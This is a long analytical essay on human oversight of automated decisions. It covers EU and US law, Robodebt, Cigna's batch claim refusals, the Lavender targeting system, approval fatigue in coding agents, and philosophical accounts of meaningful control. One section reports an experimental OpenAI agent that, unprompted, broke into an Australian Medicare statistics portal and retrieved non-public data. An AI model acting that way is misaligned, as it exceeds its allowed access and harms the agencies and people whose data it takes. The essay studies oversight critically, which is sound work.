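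Green's survey is evidence of the range of approaches and of how rarely policymakers cited any research showing that oversight works, but its totals don't show how common each approach is around the world. He didn't draw a random sample. Of the 20 texts in the largest group, 11 are EU data-protection laws or European countries' own versions of them, and 10 of the 14 documents on discretion concern software he chose because it was controversial.

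### Green's two-step argument

Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on automation bias and on people who override good advice. He also gives a real-world example, in which police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. The policies on "meaningful" input suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other information. Green replies that people often make bad decisions about when to disagree, that explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

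This is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show oversight always fails. Green himself cites a study in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and Grimon and Mills also found in a later child-protection trial that social workers could use a score well.

He then argues that the policies make matters worse, because they reassure people that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and shift accountability from the leaders and vendors who chose it to the operators.

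Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the score. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

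Green illustrates the shift in accountability with a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the chief kept the system despite knowing how often it was wrong.

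### Does the second step follow from the first?

Green attributes the harm to the failure of oversight. He is right about false reassurance, since a safeguard that works doesn't reassure anyone falsely. But he also has to show that, without the oversight requirement, officials would have improved the algorithm or done without it. *Loomis* supports him, because the court made judges' discretion a condition of using the score. Elsewhere, an agency with no duty to supply an overseer might have run the same algorithm without one. Green's documents record how officials justified their systems, so they can't show what those officials would have done under a different rule.

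The shift in accountability doesn't depend on how well overseers catch errors. Green acknowledges that even reliable oversight would let leaders and vendors escape blame. An overseer who catches 95 errors out of 100 can still be the only person punished for the other five. An agency that has to explain and pay for every error remains accountable even if its overseer catches none. Accountability shifts to the overseer when people treat the overseer's approval as the whole decision and stop asking who set up the system.

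Green's third complaint is that some systems would be unjust even if they were accurate, such as facial recognition that lets the police watch a whole city. A person who checks each match can't prevent that surveillance.

Green is right about the danger but wrong to attribute all of it to human weakness. Whether a law shifts accountability downwards depends largely on whom it penalises when the overseer fails, and that varies between laws.

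### How a token reviewer gets around "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

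Suppose a bank's software refuses loans under the contract exception to Article 22. Each rejected applicant can demand that a human reconsider. If the bank instead pays a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal, it can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. If that argument succeeds, the clerk's worthless review deprives applicants of their right to a proper one, leaving them worse off than if the bank had openly used no human at all.

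European regulators anticipated that human oversight could exist in name only. Their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR requires the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute, treating a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

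It is still hard to prove that a reviewer is a token. Constant agreement with the software, which some guidance treats as a warning sign, is not proof, because a careful reviewer of good software will nearly always agree with it too. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 decisions has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. In such a sample, a perfect reviewer and a clerk who approved every decision without opening a file would have identical records. A regulator would learn more from how long reviewers spent on each file and what they looked at.

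In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the decision to the applicant, and the lender, which would have to, wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

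The judgment moves accountability up to the company that understands the score, which is the opposite of what Green fears. But the court didn't define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that rejects 70 per cent of low scorers, and can show that it gave real thought to the others, would be much harder to classify.

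### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to select staff, banks use to assess borrowers, and public bodies use to decide on benefits. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

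Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

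Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each catches 60 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, 16 per cent get past both. But they look at the same two faces, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and more than 16 per cent will get through.

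These duties require much more than the word "solely" does, and they reflect the fact that an overseer needs help from the people who build and buy the system. But an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. Neither article covers how much time the overseer must have, unless that counts as "support", and neither requires anyone to measure how many errors she catches.

The Act doesn't fine employees who fail as overseers. Its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which can each be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A doctor who runs her own practice, however, could be both deployer and overseer. The provider is probably in breach if the interface hid the error, as is the deployer if a manager gave the job to an untrained clerk. If a trained and well-supported overseer ignored a plain warning, perhaps neither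 company broke these articles. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, which matters for the government systems that Green studied.

The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they must sue under other laws, which usually make employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work. It also does not stop an employer from dismissing the overseer, or a prosecutor from charging her under national law. The Act is therefore a counterexample to Green's claim for regulatory fines, but it gives the overseer little protection from other kinds of blame.

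These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general rule in the EU, despite its weaknesses.

### Human review in American law

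On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. An employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

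The reviewer's task under California's SB 947 became easier as the bill moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 947* (2026), reports that in June the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The final law lets the reviewer use either other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, or the data behind the automated output. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) therefore overstates the requirement when it reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence.

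This difference could decide whether someone keeps a job. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that he was on protected leave, the employer can't use the output. If she checks only the timecards, she will find the same absences and corroborate the mistake. Dismissing him might still break the laws on leave, but the review wouldn't have prevented the dismissal.

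"Primarily" creates a problem like the one with "solely". National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define the word, so an employer may claim that a manager relied mainly on his own judgment. The law partly guards against this. Once someone shows that a system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer, not the reviewer, pays the penalty of $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which gives employees no direct right to sue.

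Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those let it decide without any human input. If that is roughly right, the ban on sole reliance affects about one manager in eight. The others who use AI already involve a person, and how well that person reviews the decision matters more than whether a review takes place.

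Other American laws set different standards for the reviewer:

- A Washington State law of 2020 on government use of facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. It defines this as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision, but doesn't require that they have enough time or independent evidence.
- An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a health insurer's medical director to review certain denials individually and exercise independent medical judgment.
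- California's AB 1979 prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.
- Another new California law bans lawyers from handing core work "wholly" to AI, as ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) describes it. A lawyer who reads a draft quickly before signing it might comply.

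As written, the medical laws are the most demanding, because they require the professional to form her own view rather than just confirm the machine's. They also leave her the most exposed to blame, because the judgment will be recorded as hers even if she had only two minutes for each patient.

### Nine purposes for a human in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person might play in an automated system:

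| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt the result to an unusual case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Be someone who can answer for the result or bear liability |
| Stand-in | Represent human involvement or human values |
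| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

These roles need different people with different powers. Someone in a corrective role needs evidence that the machine didn't have. Someone there to provide friction may need only the right to wait until morning. That delay would be disastrous in a resilience role, where the overseer has to act at once. The lieutenant in the ten-second battery was really there only to bear liability, whatever her orders called her role, and a person in that position needs no power, just a name to put in the log.

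Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify whether human intervention is meant to correct errors, give reasons or show respect. SB 947 gives the reviewer a corrective task, but its supporters had other purposes too. Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, says one aim of that year's AI bills was to keep humans legally responsible for consequential decisions. The AI Act is clearer. Article 14 states that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which suggests corrective and resilience roles. An overseer could perform both without meeting the people affected.

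If a law requires a human overseer without saying what the overseer is for, an organisation can hire her for the cheapest role, and others can still judge her by the most demanding one after an accident. For example, an employer might hire a reviewer to confirm 300 outputs a day, which is enough to show that a human was involved, and then blame her for not investigating the one that was wrong.

### The case for requiring a person

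Defenders of these laws can justify them without showing that an overseer reduces the total number of errors. An employee whom software has flagged as chronically absent may know something that isn't in the data, and he needs someone to tell. A right to human review after the decision serves this purpose better than routine approval beforehand, because the reviewer sees mainly disputed cases and hears new evidence about them. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that it may come too late. Those are good reasons to make appeals easy and to suspend a dismissal or a cut in benefits until someone has heard the appeal, but not to abolish appeals.

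The argument from dignity is that a person should be able to put her case to someone who can understand it and be moved by it. Green grants that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But a reviewer protects dignity only if he listens and can change the result. Letting a woman plead with a clerk who has no power is arguably more insulting than telling her honestly that a machine has decided.

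A tribunal can also ask an overseer what she saw, how long she had and what would have happened if she had refused. The lieutenant couldn't explain the software's mistake, but she could testify to how little time and information she had. That testimony would lead an inquiry directly to the people who designed her job, provided the inquiry hadn't already decided that she was the culprit.

SB 947 makes only a modest start on this. The employer must give a dismissed employee the contact details of a human who can tell him more about the decision, but that person needn't be the reviewer. An employer could send every question to a personnel office whose staff know only that the review took place.

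## How automated decisions are reviewed in practice

Evidence of what human reviewers do in practice comes from public inquiries, lawsuits, leaked company records and interviews with staff, since a law requiring review doesn't show how reviewers do it. Much of this evidence exists only because something went wrong, so it is a poor guide to how well reviewers usually work.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money back from welfare recipients. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the software automatically raised a debt.

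Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spends the other half studying, earning nothing and claiming benefits. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would wrongly attribute A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, but many recipients' earnings vary.

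Before the scheme, staff generally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They could ask an employer for payslips and work out what the person had earned each fortnight. The government removed this step and left recipients to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

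Information Age reports that 526,000 people received Robodebt notices, while Mortgage Business reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government no longer disputes the basic failure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, then settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

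Under Robodebt, recipients no longer had anyone who would look for better evidence. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is only partly right, because a clerk told to approve any debt that matched the average would have approved the student's.

Members of an appeals tribunal did review these debts properly. They repeatedly rejected income averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued to apply the rule to everyone else for years. Davies wants this kind of message to reach the people who run a system, but officials didn't act on the rulings.

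### Who answered for Robodebt

The software followed a fixed rule that anyone could understand, and government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the rule was probably unlawful. There was therefore no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The royal commission had ample evidence about who knew what. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

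It was much harder to make individuals face consequences. In a sealed chapter, the royal commission named the people it was referring to other bodies. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six officials referred to it. It said in a statement, reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction, whereas the Public Service Commission could. By then the Public Service Commission had found seven current and former public servants in breach of their obligations, according to the Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. When it finished that September, it had found 12 in breach, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme. It could recommend fines, reprimands or demotions for serving staff, but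 could not penalise former employees.

The anti-corruption commission reopened the matter after criticism of its decision, and published a 445-page report in March 2026. An opinion piece in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, complains that coverage of the report "all but exonerated" Scott Morrison, a former social services minister who became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department. It also criticises the commission for hearing all 39 witnesses in private. The author is a critic of the process, so the piece is better evidence of continuing dissatisfaction than of the commission's conclusions.

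The state answered for Robodebt through refunds, a public inquiry and an apology from Morrison. Individual officials had to explain themselves, but personal penalties were few and came years after the harm.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Robodebt's software raised debts without a person checking them, whereas at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, a doctor signed every refusal. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX, which compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna accepts for it. If the test isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a Cigna doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

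The average of 1.2 seconds per claim comes from internal Cigna documents that the reporters obtained. The documents cover more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022. At that rate, the company's doctors spent a total of about 100 hours on these refusals.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company declined to explain further and didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also stressed that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether the patient receives care.

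The documents also show that one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. This supports the reporters' account, because even if the 1.2-second average is several times too low, she can't have read the medical records.

This doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. But some refusals were clearly wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision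 seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had looked at the case individually, so giving a reviewer more time isn't always enough to correct a mistake.

Cigna had little chance of learning about such errors from appeals, because it expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. According to a congressional letter that ProPublica also reported, about 80 per cent of refusals of another kind, for treatment that needs approval in advance, are overturned on appeal. That figure can't simply be applied to PXDX, because the two processes differ and the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

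According to The Hospitalist, patients in California have sued Cigna, claiming it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure, but this does not appear to be separate confirmation of it.

A patient is most likely to blame the doctor whose name is on the refusal letter. Unlike the lieutenant, she could presumably have opened a file or objected to the work. But others had more control. Muney's team designed the process, Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, and a former official told the reporters that the legal department had approved the idea.

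### 20 seconds in Gaza

The Israeli military used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham, reported that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. It also reported that officers could adopt the software's lists without checking why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. The investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identified only by initials.

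The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, the officer describes normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Some later accounts, such as Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, present this as what personnel typically did. A second officer, "B.", also described checks that lasted "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams. But this is testimony from a handful of people, whereas the Cigna average came from the company's own records.

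The Israeli military disputes the officers' account and has described Lavender as a database for combining intelligence, not a list of approved targets. The Conversation quotes the military's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two accounts partly agree, since both describe an initial screening by software followed by a person's involvement. They differ over what that person did. Both could be accurate, because the military's statement describes a rule while the officers describe what happened in practice. An investigator would need logs showing how long officers spent on each name, what they opened and how many names they rejected to settle the matter.

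The officers also said that about 10 per cent of Lavender's selections were errors. If that is right and applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking only whether a target was male would catch the women among them but miss every man, however carefully the officer did it. These figures don't show how many people died by mistake, because the military may not have attacked everyone on the list.

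An officer who knew about the errors and still approved a name in 20 seconds bears some responsibility, particularly if nothing stopped him from taking longer. The commanders who reportedly allowed officers to skip reviewing the intelligence bear more, because their decision applied to every target.

### A thousand targets in a day

In 2026 the US military, which uses AI to help select targets, said that it had struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, so it can't be compared with the 20 seconds of review reported for Lavender.

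If 100 teams worked in parallel around the clock, they could spend 2.4 hours on each target and still review 1,000 a day. Much of the review may also have happened earlier. Armies keep files on fixed sites such as air bases and radar stations, and officers could have approved many of these months before the first strike. A mobile missile launcher that appeared that morning would have had no such file, so officers may have reviewed it in a hurry even if the average time per target was ample.

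To work out the review time, we would need to know how many people reviewed targets, when they started, how many targets were new and how many they rejected. The military's total number of strikes includes none of this information, and it is one side's own count.

### How often people approve what an AI agent asks to do

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer in many steps, often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of these requests. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve repeated requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. The company published the figure while introducing a feature that lets software make many of these decisions, so it had a reason to present manual approval as unsatisfactory.

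Another Anthropic analysis that year found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, and they may also have been giving it harder work.

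Does 93 per cent mean that users are careless? Suppose that they answer 1,000 requests and approve 930. Very different reviewers could produce that result:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 70 requests at random | 70 | about 65 | about 65 |
| Catches about a third of them | 200 | 130 | 0 |
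| Rejects only what she dislikes | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The last row may be common, because a programmer often rejects a change that is safe but not what she wanted.

As in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the rate at which she rejects correct outputs, her approval rate is 1 − *ce* − *f*(1 − *e*). The approval rate alone can't determine all three. A high rate may therefore mean that the system makes few errors or that the reviewer isn't paying attention, and only independently identified errors can show which.

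If a system's error rate is known, the approval rate can be used to calculate the minimum share of outputs that were wrong but approved. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers approve 98 per cent, they rejected only 2 per cent, so at least 8 per cent of all outputs were wrong and approved. The same calculation could be made for the Israeli military's use of Lavender if the military published how many of the system's selections its officers had rejected. To estimate an error rate, independent experts can re-examine a random sample of decisions using all the evidence, or an employer can plant errors. Complaints and appeals are a poor guide to the error rate when hardly anyone makes them.

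A short review time can show that a reviewer could not have examined a case fully. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, and twenty seconds is long enough to check whether a suspect is male but too short to examine the intelligence on him. A long review time proves much less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. A short review can also be harmless if the question is simple, such as whether a hospital has sent the same bill twice.

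### The Medicare incident

Approval rates don't count actions an agent takes without asking. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Nobody had told it to break in, and nobody was approving its individual actions.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's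 office heard of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. The government has not released its own review, so outsiders can't check either statement against its findings.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had contacted technical people because they treated the breach as a technical matter. He told the inquiry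 that OpenAI now notifies those affected even when it has only partial information, and monitors its agents in real time during training. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Parliament could question OpenAI only because the company had reported itself. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that such reports were voluntary. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it might have escaped accountability without anyone outside the company knowing.

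The break-in and the delay also raise different questions of blame. Whether anyone is to blame for the break-in depends on what OpenAI's staff knew about how such agents behave, and on why they ran this one without the safeguards of the company's public models. The delay is much simpler because people at OpenAI decided when to tell the agency, and they had known about the incident for at least 29 days by then.

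OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty for either. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Australian reporting, says the company probably committed no crime under existing law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally complained. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents.

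The review also recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

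## What an overseer needs in order to be fairly held responsible

Nobody approved the individual actions of OpenAI's agent when it entered the Medicare portal. Even if someone had, that person might have had little control, like the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed refusals without opening the files. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to work out what an overseer needs, besides being present, to be fairly blamed for an outcome.

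### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many diplomats and scholars adopted it, but nobody had defined it in detail, so engineers didn't know what to build.

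*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines such control by drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold, roughly, that a person is responsible for an action if it came from her own way of making decisions and that way can respond to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child controls her car in this sense even if no child appears, but she doesn't if someone has secretly drugged her.

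Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for machines. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A system meets this condition if it would behave differently if those reasons were different. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who wants his self-driving car to get him home in time for a football match, but also wants to arrive safely. A car that takes sharp turns at high speed is following his instruction but not tracking his reasons.

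*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons and changes when those reasons change. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between an operator and a machine, but tracking doesn't require anyone to be steering at the time.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one human who helped to design or operate it. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for it. An organisation can't meet this condition just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski argues that, in the Tempe crash, naming the safety driver would satisfy tracing only if she had suitable training and the car's design made it feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

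A system could meet both conditions without an overseer, and having one doesn't guarantee that it meets either. The ten-second battery fails tracking because everyone involved would want to spare an air ambulance, but neither the software nor the lieutenant receives any information that could identify one. It might still pass tracing if a ministry official understood the software's error rate and knew that he would have to answer for it. The official, not the lieutenant, would then be responsible. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly calls the requirement that an operator be "in the kill chain" too loose on its own.

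Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons don't always favour one action. Suppose hiring software must choose between an experienced applicant and a more imaginative one, and the employer's reasons support both equally. Either choice fits those reasons, so tracking them can't settle which one the software should make. We also shouldn't blame a reviewer for letting the software's choice stand if the alternative was no better.

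### The four conditions

Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so it doesn't establish whether a particular overseer is that person. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address this more directly. They assume the overseer's main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

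First, an overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This rules out someone who can only watch, or who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to object that everybody ignores. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a worker who could stop a production line at great expense has causal power.

The second condition is epistemic access, which means the overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, and she may not need to know how the software works. An overseer who has a working stop button but no way to tell when to press it doesn't meet this condition.

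An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is having a seizure or is badly short of sleep may lack it, as may a normally attentive person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who instinctively hits the stop button as acting under her own control, so acting quickly doesn't by itself rule out self-control.

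The last condition is that the overseer has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions might have all the power and knowledge he needs and use them to reject good candidates. An overseer may also have a conflict of interest. A personnel manager whose job is to invite only the best applicants may be reluctant to correct the software's unfairness if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

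Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. An overseer is therefore effective if she is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. This explains why the racist admissions officer is a bad overseer but fully to blame. His intentions are his own fault, whereas an overseer who lacks a working stop button usually can't install one herself.

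But the theory needs an exception for overseers who are at fault for losing a condition of responsibility. Sterz and colleagues mention substances as a reason for lacking self-control, and an overseer who gets drunk before her shift may well lack it when the alarm sounds. She is still to blame, just as John was to blame for failing to read the sign above the treadmill button.

The conditions are also matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, since a person checking film recommendations needs less than one checking missile targets. That flexibility is reasonable in a theory, but an employer could use it to claim that almost any arrangement is sufficient.

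### Seven requirements that an inspector could check

The four conditions are more useful as requirements that an outsider could check. The evidence for the seven requirements below varies in strength.

An overseer first needs the authority to refuse, because someone who can't change an outcome doesn't control it. The authority has to work in practice as well as on paper, which it doesn't if a supervisor reinstates every output the overseer rejects.

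The overseer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine, since otherwise she can only trust its output or guess. The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial could compare the score with the details of the new allegation, which the algorithm didn't have. It helps if she studies this information before she sees the machine's output. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score may notice mainly the facts that support it. Making people think about a case for themselves before they decide seems to reduce this effect, although they like the system less.

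It seems obvious that an overseer needs enough time to act, though experiments disagree about whether moderate time pressure makes people follow machines more. Extreme cases are clearer. In the Tempe crash, the software's first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that this is about as long as a person takes to react. The alert came too late for even a highly skilled operator to use.

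An overseer's competence includes knowing the task and how the particular machine fails. According to Sterz and colleagues, practising on a system's errors can make people better at spotting them. But a training certificate doesn't prove competence. Trained physicians still scored lower when ChatGPT's answers contained planted errors, and skill can fade once the machine does most of the work.

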